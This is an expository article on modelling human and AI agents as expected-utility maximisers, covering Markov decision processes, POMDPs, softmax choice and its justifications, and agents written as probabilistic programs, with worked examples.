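# Modelling human and AI agents as expected-utility maximisers with Markov decision processes and probabilistic programs

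## Agents, utilities and Markov decision processes

An expected-utility model describes an agent by its beliefs and values, and derives its actions from them. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Economists use such models to analyse choices under risk, engineers use them to control robots, and psychologists use them to study how people understand one another. When the agent acts repeatedly and each action changes what can happen next, the model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP).

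Suppose a hungry woman leaves her office in a small town. There is a donut shop one block to the west and a cafe three blocks to the east. A friend who knows her tastes might want to predict where she will eat, while a stranger who watches her set off might want to infer her tastes from her route. Both need an account of how her tastes, the street plan and her beliefs about the town together produce the route she takes.

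*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan with chapters dated from 2016 to 2019, is built largely around the example of a man named Bob, who walks from work through a grid of streets to a salad bar, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut chain. The book's contribution was to combine existing methods in short programs that readers can run and edit, so that the same model can compute Bob's route from his tastes or infer his tastes from his route. When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford announced the book, it described the aim as a model that predicts human behaviour from preferences and beliefs when the agent only partly knows its surroundings.

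### The parts of the model

A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the hungry woman, it is the block she is standing on. In each state she can take certain actions, here a step west or a step east. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a quiet street every step succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in general they can lie in between. In an example from the University of Queensland's online textbook, a delivery company that sends a vehicle for inspection has an 80% chance of finding that it needs no further work, a 15% chance of minor repairs and a 5% chance of major ones. The last part is a utility function, U(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s. Machine-learning texts call this single-step score a reward.

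"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A modeller can still account for history by including any relevant part of it in the state. In the Queensland example, the vehicle's state includes the kilometres it has driven since its last check.

The model also needs a horizon, the number of steps the agent has left. If the horizon is unlimited, the total reward may grow forever. The standard remedy is to multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, so that the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … stays finite. A walk to lunch needs no discounting because it ends.

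Solving an MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy covers more than a plan does, because it also specifies what to do in states the agent reaches by accident. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a hiker who can reach a peak by a short path above a steep drop or by a longer way round. In dry weather she takes the short path. If mud gives every step a 10% chance of going sideways, her best first move is towards the longer way. But she may slip onto the short path, and her policy also specifies what to do there. An observer who saw only that walk might wrongly conclude that she had chosen the dangerous path.

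### One walk by hand

Suppose the woman gets a utility of 4 from the donut shop and 10 from the cafe, and loses 1 for each step. Her total utility is 4 − 1 = 3 if she goes to the donut shop and 10 − 3 = 7 if she goes to the cafe, so she should walk east.

With two routes nobody needs more machinery than that. With many routes, or with chance in the transitions, it is easier to work backwards from the end, by way of action values. The action value Q(s, a, h) is the expected total utility of taking action a in state s with h steps left and then continuing by some stated policy:

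Q(s, a, h) = U(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. V(s′, h − 1) is the value of being in s′ with h − 1 steps left, and it is zero once time has run out or the walk has ended. If the agent always chooses the action with the highest value, V is that highest value, and the recursion is a form of the Bellman equation. Under any other policy, V is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. FlipPy's *Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial for a Python probabilistic programming library, sets out the same calculation one horizon at a time.

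In the town, the block next to the cafe is the place to start. A step east from there costs 1 and earns 10, which makes 9. One block further back, a step east costs 1 and leads to a position worth 9, which makes 8, and from the office it makes 7. If she has at least four steps left, the full set of values is this:

| Position | Value of a step west | Value of a step east |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 3 | 7 |
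| One block east | 6 | 8 |
| Two blocks east | 7 | 9 |

The best policy is to go east everywhere. The table also shows that turning back two blocks from the office lowers her utility by 2, because she wastes one step going the wrong way and another returning. Such differences matter once the model allows for mistakes, as the softmax rule does by making better actions more probable but not certain.

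A shorter horizon can reverse the answer. If her lunch break allows two steps, she can't reach the cafe, so a step east only lowers her utility and the donuts are her best choice, with a utility of 3. With the longer horizon, going east is best at any cost below 3 a step, so predicting her route correctly would not show that the modeller had the cost right.

Bob's problem in the book has the same structure on a larger map. He gets a utility of 1 from donuts, 2 from noodles and 3 from salad, and loses 0.1 with each step. The salad bar is seven steps away and gives him a total utility of 2.3, compared with 1.5 for the noodle shop, which is five steps away. Calculating every branching route separately takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon. If the program stores each value the first time it calculates it and then reuses it, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states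 and steps.

### What the numbers mean

When a cafe is "worth 10", the 10 is its utility. *Modelling Rational Agents*, the opening chapter of a philosophy course on belief and choice, treats utility as covering everything that moves an agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles, and not just money or self-interest. The chapter uses a mushroom to show why the strength of a desire matters as well as its direction. Suppose you think the mushroom has an 80% chance of being edible and a 20% chance of being a death cap. Eating a good one has a utility of +1, dying −100, and staying hungry −1. The expected utility of eating it is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it alone has a utility of −1, so that is the better choice, even though eating the mushroom would probably turn out well.

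That calculation needs real quantities, and early in the twentieth century many economists doubted that there were any. The ordinalists among them held that choices reveal only a ranking, such as cafe over donuts and donuts over nothing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how Frank Ramsey got round this in 1926 by noticing that choices between gambles reveal more than choices between sure things. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

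To apply the method to the woman in the town, we assign a utility of 10 to her favourite outcome, the cafe, and 0 to the worst, no lunch. We then offer her a choice between donuts for certain and a gamble between the cafe and no lunch, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 40% chance of the cafe, donuts have a utility of 4. The textbook section *One-Off Decisions* sets a delivery robot's utilities in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 100. An outcome has a utility of 35 if the robot is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst.

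Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure yields a consistent scale whenever preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence, the most disputed axiom, requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is, and likewise for any other odds. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so 0, 4 and 10 serve as well as 0, 40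 and 100.

However, the zero point is arbitrary only for whole outcomes, and in an MDP the whole outcome is the entire walk. Adding 2 to the utility of every step would change each step's utility from −1 to 1, and the woman would do best to pace up and down the street and enter the cafe at the last permitted moment. The MDP also assumes that a walk's utility is the sum of the utilities of its steps, which does not follow from the four axioms.

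The theorem also does not show that anyone satisfies the axioms. Some well-known laboratory experiments with gambles suggest that people often violate them. Whether a rational agent must satisfy them is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility lists four sources of difficulty for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

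Even an agent that fits the axioms perfectly need not calculate anything. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says that rational choosers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that theorems of this kind cannot be used to explain what utilities and degrees of belief are, or to justify maximising expected utility. If they are right, finding a utility function that fits a person's choices does not show that anything in the person corresponds to it.

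### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the woman has known everything relevant about the town. Suppose now that the cafe is sometimes closed, and that she can find out only by walking up to the door. If it is closed, she has lost 3 by walking there, and going back for donuts would gain her nothing, because the walk would lower her utility by 4 and the donuts are worth 4. With an even chance that the cafe is open, walking east has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−3) = 2. This is less than the 3 she gets from donuts, so she turns west, even though her tastes have not changed.

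Now suppose she can see the cafe's lights from one block east of the office. If they are off, she turns back with a total utility of 1. Walking east has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, and is again the best choice. Part of the first step's value is the information it gives her about whether the lights are on.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, handles cases like this one. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each in each state. Since the agent cannot see the state, its best choice seems to depend on everything it has done and observed so far, as MIT (2026) course notes put the difficulty. The way out is to summarise that history in a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

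b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here the sum runs over the states s the agent might have been in, and gives the probability of each new state after the action but before the observation. The factor O, the probability of the observation in the new state, then gives more weight to states that fit what the agent saw. The probability of each next belief depends only on the current belief and the action, so a POMDP can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and the earlier recursion applies.

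The standard illustration has a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other. In FlipPy's version, the treasure adds 10 to the agent's utility, the tiger subtracts 100, and every action subtracts 1. When the agent listens, it hears a roar from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side otherwise. Opening a door at random yields −46 on average. One roar from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 85%, but opening the right-hand door still yields −7.5 on average, because a 15% chance of the tiger outweighs an 85% chance of the treasure. A second roar from the left raises the probability to about 97%, and opening the right-hand door then yields about 5.7 on average. If the second roar comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 50%, and the agent has lost 2 by listening twice.

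According to MIT's notes, the shortcut of acting as if the most likely state were certain treats quite different beliefs alike. An agent 51% sure that the tiger is on the left would open the right-hand door just as readily as one 99% sure, though the first can expect a loss of about 45 and the second a gain of about 8.

Evans and colleagues point out that the time needed for full planning over beliefs can grow exponentially, or worse, with the size of the problem, and that people in laboratories make systematic errors even on small POMDPs that a computer solves easily. The optimal POMDP planner is therefore implausible as a literal description of thought for all but small problems, but it may still predict choices well where people have found good shortcuts.

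### Deciding, predicting and explaining

The same equations serve different purposes, each with its own standard of success. An engineer who uses an MDP to decide what a robot should do wants to find an action with high expected utility in reasonable time. The delivery robot in *One-Off Decisions* can take a short way with a 20% risk of an accident or a long way with a 1% risk, and it can wear pads that soften a fall but slow the robot down. Taking the short way with pads has the highest expected utility, 83, compared with 80.6 for the short way without them. This choice is good if the probabilities and utilities behind it are good, even if the robot then falls. The engineer doesn't need to ask whether the robot "really" wants anything.

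A model used for prediction is tested on behaviour it has not seen. It should give high probability to what the agent then does, and it should beat simpler rules. If the woman has eaten at the cafe thirty days running, the MDP predicts the cafe for tomorrow, but so does the rule that she will do whatever she did yesterday. The two predictions can differ when her circumstances change. Suppose her office moves, so that the cafe is eight blocks away and another donut shop is still one block away. The cafe's total utility is now 2 and the donut shop's is 3, so the MDP predicts that she will switch, while the habit rule predicts that she will not. Being optimal does not in itself make a model better for prediction. Evans and colleagues accept optimal models for practical decisions wherever the computation is feasible, but for learning what people want they accept them only where the models fit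 human data.

*Modelling Rational Agents* defends the model as an idealisation and holds that leaving out details is no objection to it. That seems right for a theory of what all rational choice has in common. The defence is weaker when the aim is to predict where the woman will eat lunch, if her choice depends on one of the missing details.

An explanation of her behaviour has to identify her reasons as well as predict her route. She may go east because she loves the coffee, because a friend works there, or because she wrongly believes that the donut shop has closed. Each of these reasons predicts the same walk on an ordinary day. To tell them apart, an observer has to see what she does when only one thing changes, such as when she learns that the donut shop is open or when her friend has the day off. A model explains her behaviour to the extent that its utilities and beliefs still predict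 what she does under such changes.

Without that test, the model can end up only redescribing what the agent did. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to each action the agent took and 0 to every other. That function fits the record perfectly but doesn't predict what the woman will do on a street she has never walked down. The modeller can avoid this problem by choosing a few stable utilities, for things like coffee and walking, and fixing them before the next observation.

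*Modelling Rational Agents* sketches a view on which having certain beliefs and desires is, very roughly, just acting in ways that make sense in light of them. Some philosophers would therefore say that if a utility function kept predicting an agent's behaviour through enough changes of circumstance, it would be the explanation, and there would be nothing further to discover. Meacham and Weisberg's argument implies that the representation theorem alone cannot establish this view, though other arguments might support it. In practice the dispute matters most for people, because nobody can look up their utilities. The programmer of a simulated walker wrote down its utilities and can check whether an observer's inference recovers them.

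## Softmax choice and its justifications

An agent that always takes the best action makes the same choice whenever it faces the same situation. People are less regular. The woman who prefers the cafe will still have donuts on some days, and a single such day would refute a model that gave it a probability of zero. The softmax rule gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher expected utility:

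P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over every available action b. The noise parameter α controls how strongly choice depends on expected utility. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

Evans and colleagues introduce the rule with the example of Tom, who is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The Italian restaurant is four times as likely to serve a spectacular meal, but also four times as likely to serve a bad one. Compared with a good meal, a spectacular one adds only 2 to Tom's utility, while a bad one takes away 16. The Italian restaurant's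 expected utility is therefore 3.2, against 5.3 for the French one. At α = 1 the odds in favour of the French restaurant are exp(2.1), or about 8.2 to 1, so Tom goes there 89% of the time. He goes there 55% of the time at α = 0.1 and 99.997% of the time at α = 5.

Many other formulas turn utilities into probabilities. For instance, under the ε-greedy rule the agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. Theorists have derived the exponential formula from several different starting points. Three of these derivations matter most here because the same numbers mean different things in each.

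### From stable odds

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. If Tom picks French food eight times as often as Italian, he should keep to that ratio after a Thai restaurant opens, even though he will visit both old places less often. Given this axiom, each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If we give one reference option a weight of 1, the weight of every other option is its odds against the reference.

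The axiom does not specify how the weights depend on utility. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding the same number to both utilities should not change the odds. The odds must therefore depend only on the difference between the two utilities. If the weights equalled the utilities instead, the odds of Tom choosing French would be 5.3 to 3.2, or about 1.7 to 1, and adding 10 to both utilities would cut them to about 1.2 to 1.

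Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how the exponential then follows. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one option over another when their utilities differ by d. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). If better options always get higher probability, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(αd) with α > 0. The argument needs at least three options. With only two, other S-shaped curves would also satisfy Luce's axiom, so the axiom alone does not justify softmax for experiments that offer people pairs of options.

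This derivation requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed, which an observer can check. It assumes nothing about what happens inside the chooser.

### From utility that the observer cannot see

Another justification assumes that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that the observer cannot see part of that utility. The economist Daniel McFadden developed this approach for practical use in work that included *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Looking back in Access Magazine, he described a population with varied tastes, in which a change in cost moves the people near a tipping point from one option to another. The probabilities in such a model can therefore reflect differences between people, even when each person's choices are quite predictable.

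Suppose option a has a total utility of u(a) + ε(a). The observer knows u(a), and the noise ε(a) comes from a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that the noise is below x is exp(−exp(−αx)). The chance that the total utility of a is below x is therefore exp(−w(a) × exp(−αx)), where w(a) = exp(α × u(a)).

We then convert each total utility X into a waiting time, exp(−αX), so that the option with the highest utility has the shortest wait. The chance that the wait for option a lasts longer than t is exp(−w(a) × t), the same as for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate w(a). When several independent alarms are running, the chance that a particular one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probability of choosing option a is therefore w(a) / Σ w(b), which is the softmax rule.

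In this derivation, α also sets the size of the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/α by the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*. At α = 0.1, the noise on each of Tom's restaurants has a standard deviation of about 13, much larger than the difference of 2.1 between them. At α = 5, the standard deviation is about 0.26, much smaller than that difference.

These results require the noise to be independent across options, equally spread, and Gumbel-distributed. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, call Gumbel noise a rather specific sort of error, since large upward shocks are more likely than equally large downward ones. Normally distributed noise gives a different formula. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, connected this derivation with Luce's by showing that, with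 three or more options and independent noise with the same distribution for each, choices satisfy Luce's axiom only if the noise is Gumbel.

An example from Pitis shows how other noise can break the axiom. Option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal chances, and b is worth 0 or 4. An agent that takes whichever is higher picks a in three of the four equally likely cases, so the odds are 3 to 1. Adding an option c that is always worth 3 changes the choice from a to c when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, so the odds of a over b fall to 2 to 1.

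### From a cost of leaving the default

In the remaining derivation the agent chooses the probabilities themselves. It starts with a default policy p₀, perhaps a habit, and pays a cost for departing from it. It looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × u(a) − (1/α) × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/p₀(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p₀. It is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent departs from it. Let p*(a) = p₀(a) × exp(α × u(a)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The whole expression then equals (1/α) × ln Z minus 1/α times the divergence of π from p*. Since a divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies match, the best policy is π = p*. If the default gives every action the same probability, p* is the ordinary softmax policy.

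If the default is uneven, the agent's past behaviour influences its choices. Suppose Tom goes to the Italian restaurant 90% of the time out of habit. At α = 1 he picks French only 48% of the time, compared with 89% without the habit. At α = 5 the habit hardly matters, and he picks French more than 99.9% of the time.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) interpret 1/α as the price of a unit of information and let it vary with the time available for the decision. A separate bias term for each option sets the initial choice probabilities, which reflect prior information and memory. If a deadline keeps the price of information high, choices stay close to those initial probabilities. In a related model by Matejka and McKay, the chooser first decides how much to find out about the options. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*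 that this model covers only a single choice. Extending it to a sequence of choices would mean including the chooser's changing beliefs in the state.

The same mathematics can be interpreted without assuming any cost to the agent. With an even default, the cost is smallest when the policy has the most entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Franke and Degen imagine a modeller who knows that Alex's three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 1, and that Alex achieves an average utility of 0.75. Alex might choose the options with probabilities 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or with probabilities 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Both policies fit, but the modeller has no grounds for treating the two equally good options differently. Among all the policies that achieve 0.75, the softmax policy has the most entropy, and here it is the second policy, with α at about 0.41. On this interpretation, softmax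 represents the modeller's caution when the source of the agent's errors is unknown. The modeller must still accept entropy as the right measure of caution and average utility as the right quantity to hold fixed.

### Differences, units and α

Because the odds are exp(α × difference), adding 100 to the utility of both restaurants doesn't change them. Tom is as likely to err between two excellent restaurants as between two terrible ones, provided the gap is the same. The parameter α is the logarithm of the odds when the gap is one unit of utility, and doubling α squares the odds. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 raises Tom's odds from about 8.2:1 to about 67:1.

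Multiplying the utilities by a number does change the predictions, but dividing α by the same number reverses the change. A Tom with expected utilities of 3.2 and 5.3 and α = 1 makes the same choices as a Tom with 32 and 53 and α = 0.1. We can therefore infer only the product of α and the utility gap from his choices. However many restaurant visits we observe, we can't distinguish a Tom who cares a little and chooses carefully from one who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

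Pitis concludes that claims about the right value of α are meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. This matters when engineers train language models on human feedback, because they set both a scale for the learned rewards and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty, so searching over both settings wastes effort.

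*Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) proposes α as a measure of how consistently a person's choices track expected utility. It can be used to compare one person's choices in two settings if their utilities are the same in both. When comparing two people, a higher α could mean more consistent choices or stronger preferences, unless evidence other than the choices establishes how much each person cares. Ratios of one person's utility differences are safer to interpret because α cancels. If the difference between two restaurants shifts Tom's log-odds as much as a seven-block walk does, that difference is worth seven blocks to him whatever his α.

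### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose half of a town's commuters take the train and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half of the commuters should still take the train. But under Luce's axiom the odds between the train and the red bus stay even, and the blue bus is exactly as good as the red one. Softmax therefore gives each of the three options a third, so the predicted share of commuters taking the train falls from a half to a third. Rodríguez presents this as a classical case in which the model works badly, and the economist Gérard Debreu had raised the underlying problem by 1960.

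Softmax fails here because its random-utility derivation assumes that the noise on each option is independent. A commuter who dislikes buses this morning dislikes buses of both colours, so the noise on the two buses is correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, judged the independence property quite unrealistic in many situations and proposed a model that allows correlated noise across options.

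Another repair, the nested logit model, groups similar options and applies softmax twice, once between groups and once within them. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the value of the bus group as the utility of one bus plus (1/μ) × ln 2, where μ is the equivalent of α for the choice between the two buses. If μ equals the α for the choice between train and bus, the buses together get two thirds of the commuters, as before. If μ is ten times as large, because the buses hardly differ, they get about 52%. As the buses become identical, their combined share falls back towards one half. A default policy can also correct the shares. If it gives the train a probability of one half and each bus one quarter, and all the utilities are equal, the final shares match those probabilities. Both methods require the modeller to know beforehand which options are duplicates.

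Modellers can easily create duplicate actions by accident. In the hungry woman's town, one block east of the office, a step east is worth 2 more than a step west, so at α = 1 she steps east with probability 0.88. If the modeller splits "step east" into walking on the north pavement and walking on the south pavement, the total probability of stepping east rises to 0.94, though nothing about her has changed. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct reply 9%. The list of actions is therefore a substantive assumption of any softmax model, and a modeller can test it by checking whether the odds between two actions shift when a third is added or removed.

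### Choices in a sequence

In an MDP, the softmax rule applies to action values:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a))

The value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and an agent whose choices are noisy now will probably still make noisy choices then. The agent in FlipPy's tutorial accounts for this by averaging over its own future choices, so that V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a). Its values therefore include the chance of future mistakes, and it tends to avoid states where a mistake would greatly reduce its expected utility.

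The models that Rawat and Rust survey use a different value, known as the log-sum-exp:

V(s) = (1/α) × ln Σ exp(α × Q(s, a))

The log-sum-exp value of a state comes from the random-utility model. When the agent reaches state s, it will see the noise on each action and take the action with the highest total of value plus noise, so the state is worth the average of that highest total. The first ring among several alarms behaves like the ring of a single alarm whose rate is the sum of theirs, and for the same reason the highest total has a Gumbel distribution, like the noise itself. If the modeller shifts the noise to average zero, the average of the highest total is the log-sum-exp.

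The two values differ even when a state offers just two actions, both worth Q. The averaging agent values the state at Q, while the log-sum-exp is (1/α) × ln(2 × exp(αQ)), which equals Q + (ln 2)/α. The extra (ln 2)/α is about 0.69 at α = 1 and 6.9 at α = 0.1. It makes sense if the agent's noise reflects real but passing tastes, because a second option lets her follow her taste of the moment. It doesn't make sense if the noise is error, because she then gains no benefit from a second option that is no better than the first.

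In the hungry woman's town the difference shows up in her route. We can keep her utilities as they were and let her walk for as long as she likes with α = 1:

| How she values later choices | Value of standing at the office | Chance of turning back two blocks east |
|---|---|---|
| As if she will always choose the best action | 7.0 | 12% |
| Averaging over her own noise | 6.5 | 8% |
| Log-sum-exp | 7.3 | 16% |

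The averaging agent turns back least often, since turning back means more choices and so more chances to go wrong. The log-sum-exp agent turns back twice as often, and it values the office at more than 7, although no route earns more than 7. The steps and meals of its walks earn about 6.2 on average, and the remaining 1.1 of the office's value comes from having choices along the way. All three agents follow a softmax rule with the same utilities and α, so an observer who assumes the wrong agent will infer the woman's tastes incorrectly.

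When α is below about 0.35 in this town, the log-sum-exp agent's bonus for a fresh choice at every corner outweighs the penalty for the steps, and the value of the office grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Pitis found a similar threshold, at about 0.38, in a problem where one of the actions doubles the weight of the future. The best fixed policy in that problem has a value of 20, but below the threshold the log-sum-exp recursion has no finite solution.

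The bonus also conflicts with the axioms behind expected utility. By the independence axiom, a random mixture of actions is worth the average of the actions' values, but the log-sum-exp is always greater than that average. Pitis answers that the axiom should govern chance imposed by the world, not the agent's own choices. Pitis proves that if being able to choose has value in itself, and an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it, then the bonus must equal the entropy of the policy divided by α. Pitis acknowledges that the second condition is strong and that the proof takes the value of choice as given. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason, from an economist's standpoint, why people should care about the entropy of their policies. In their own models, the entropy term represents the average of rewards that the agent sees but the observer doesn't.

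The bonus depends on how the modeller writes the cost. In the version with a default policy, the value of a state is (1/α) × ln Σ p₀(a) × exp(α × Q(s, a)). With a uniform default over two equally good actions, this equals Q, so there is no bonus. The two versions give identical behaviour in a one-off choice, but can lead to different behaviour in a sequence where some states offer more actions than others.

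### What the noise stands for

Evans and colleagues adopt softmax as a simple, tractable model of suboptimal choice and treat the noise as human error. They acknowledge its main limitation, that it covers random slips but not people's systematic mistakes. Econometricians such as Rust usually assume that the agent makes no mistakes and acts on factors missing from the data. The maximum-entropy argument involves no claim about the agent and explains the randomness by the modeller's ignorance. Franke and Degen add that the randomness may be useful, because an agent in a changing world must occasionally try second-best options to learn whether they have improved.

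Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, object to the first of these views. Their Alice goes to one bar 55% of the time and to another 45%. A softmax model with α = 1 fits her choices if the first bar's utility is about 0.2 higher. Calling her behaviour "approximately optimal" implies that she would do best to go to the first bar every time. But her visits to the second bar aren't mistakes, because on some evenings she wants a crowd and loud music, and on others she wants to read. Likewise Bob, who has scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, would probably be less happy if he had to eat eggs every day. Tolpin and Dobkin think it contradictory to call people suboptimal for failing to maximise rewards that the modeller made up to describe their choices.

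This seems right about breakfast, and it is a serious problem for anyone who reads all softmax noise as error. A user of softmax can still accept the example and keep the formula by adopting the random-utility reading, on which Bob takes the breakfast he prefers each morning and so never chooses suboptimally. The two readings fit the same choice frequencies with the same utilities, but they disagree about whether Bob would be better off without porridge. At α = 1, eggs have a utility about 0.41 higher than porridge. If porridge mornings are errors, removing porridge raises his expected utility by 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16 a day. If they reflect passing tastes, removing it lowers his expected utility by −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 a day.

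Another reply is to enlarge the state. Bob may like variety, in which case the state should include yesterday's breakfast, and a policy with no randomness could produce his mix of eggs and porridge. This can be tested, because he will have eggs three mornings running about 22% of the time if his choices are independent from day to day, and less often if he likes variety. The error reading also fits some cases well, such as a typist who hits the wrong key and immediately corrects it. The correction is evidence of error that doesn't depend on the utilities the modeller assigned.

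Tolpin and Dobkin propose dropping rewards and describing preferences directly as probabilities. Alice's wish to meet Bob becomes the probability that she would go to his bar if she knew where he was heading and otherwise had no preference between the two bars. They show that the resulting choices still follow a softmax rule, with the log-odds of those probabilities as rewards, so for this kind of choice the disagreement is about interpretation, not predicted behaviour. Their model gives an awkward result when Alice slightly prefers the first bar, would join Bob 90% of the time if she knew where he was, and believes that he goes to the first bar 55% of the time. Both considerations favour the first bar, yet she goes there only about 60% of the time. Tolpin and Dobkin criticise an earlier model of the same story for a similar result, arguing that an Alice who wants to meet Bob should always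 go where he is more likely to be. They can answer that in their model her wish to meet him is a matter of degree, but this will not persuade someone who thinks she is making a mistake.

The interpretation matters most to anyone who acts on Bob's behalf. An assistant that treats his porridge choices as errors will order eggs every day, while one that attributes them to passing tastes will ask him each morning. We can't tell which assistant is right from how often he has chosen each breakfast. It would help to know whether he regrets the porridge afterwards or would pay to keep it on the menu.

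## Writing an agent as a probabilistic program

The equations for action values and softmax choice fit into about a dozen lines of code in a programming language that can handle probabilities. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it can return a different result each time. The modeller is interested in the distribution of those results. Building an agent requires only three operations.

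Sampling makes a random choice. For example, flip(0.7) returns true 70% of the time. The second operation, condition, discards every run in which some statement is false. In an example from Evans and colleagues' chapter *Agents as probabilistic programs*, a program flips three fair coins and conditions on exactly two heads. Only three of the eight equally likely results remain, and the first coin is heads in two of them, so the probability that it is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The third operation, factor, is a softer version of condition. It adds a number x to the log-score of a run, which multiplies the run's weight by exp(x). If the program replaces the condition with a factor equal to the number of heads, every result remains possible, but three heads is e³, or about 20, times as likely as none.

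An inference command then collects the runs, adds up the weights for each result and rescales the totals into probabilities. The modeller writes only the steps that generate a run.

For example, suppose that Tom wants pizza and that only the Italian restaurant serves it. The program draws a restaurant at random, conditions on the meal being pizza and returns the restaurant. Only runs that draw the Italian restaurant meet the condition, so the program always returns that one. Researchers call this planning as inference, because the program treats the action as an unknown and infers it from the result that Tom wants. Tom hasn't eaten yet, so the program is conditioning on a meal he hasn't observed. This still finds the right action here because each restaurant always serves the same dish.

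### From one choice to a sequence

When the meals vary, Tom needs the restaurant that is better on average, and the program uses factor:

```
chooseRestaurant():
    infer:
        restaurant = draw uniformly from [Italian, French]
        factor(α × expectedUtility(restaurant))
        return restaurant
```

The function expectedUtility runs a separate inference over the possible meals and returns their average utility, which is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one. At α = 1, runs that choose the Italian restaurant have a weight of ½ × exp(3.2), and runs that choose the French one have a weight of ½ × exp(5.3). The halves cancel, leaving the softmax rule, and Tom goes to the French restaurant 89% of the time. If the modeller replaces the uniform draw with one that picks the Italian restaurant 90% of the time, the program becomes the version with a default policy, and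 Tom goes to the French restaurant 48% of the time.

A walk through town needs two functions that call each other:

```
agent(state, stepsLeft):
    infer:
        action = draw uniformly from actions(state)
        factor(α × expectedUtility(state, action, stepsLeft))
        return action

expectedUtility(state, action, stepsLeft):
    average over runs of:
        next = draw from transition(state, action)
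        if next ends the walk or stepsLeft = 1:
            return utility(state, action)
        nextAction = draw from agent(next, stepsLeft - 1)
        return utility(state, action)
               + expectedUtility(next, nextAction, stepsLeft - 1)
```

Suppose the hungry woman is at her office with three steps left and α = 1. The program calls expectedUtility once for each direction. The call for west returns 3, because that step ends at the donut shop. The call for east moves her one block and calls agent again with two steps left, and the calls continue until she reaches the cafe or runs out of steps. The program computes the values in the same order as the hand calculation, but those for the two earlier steps are slightly below 8 and 7, because they include a small chance that she will turn round later. She sets off east with a probability of about 98%.

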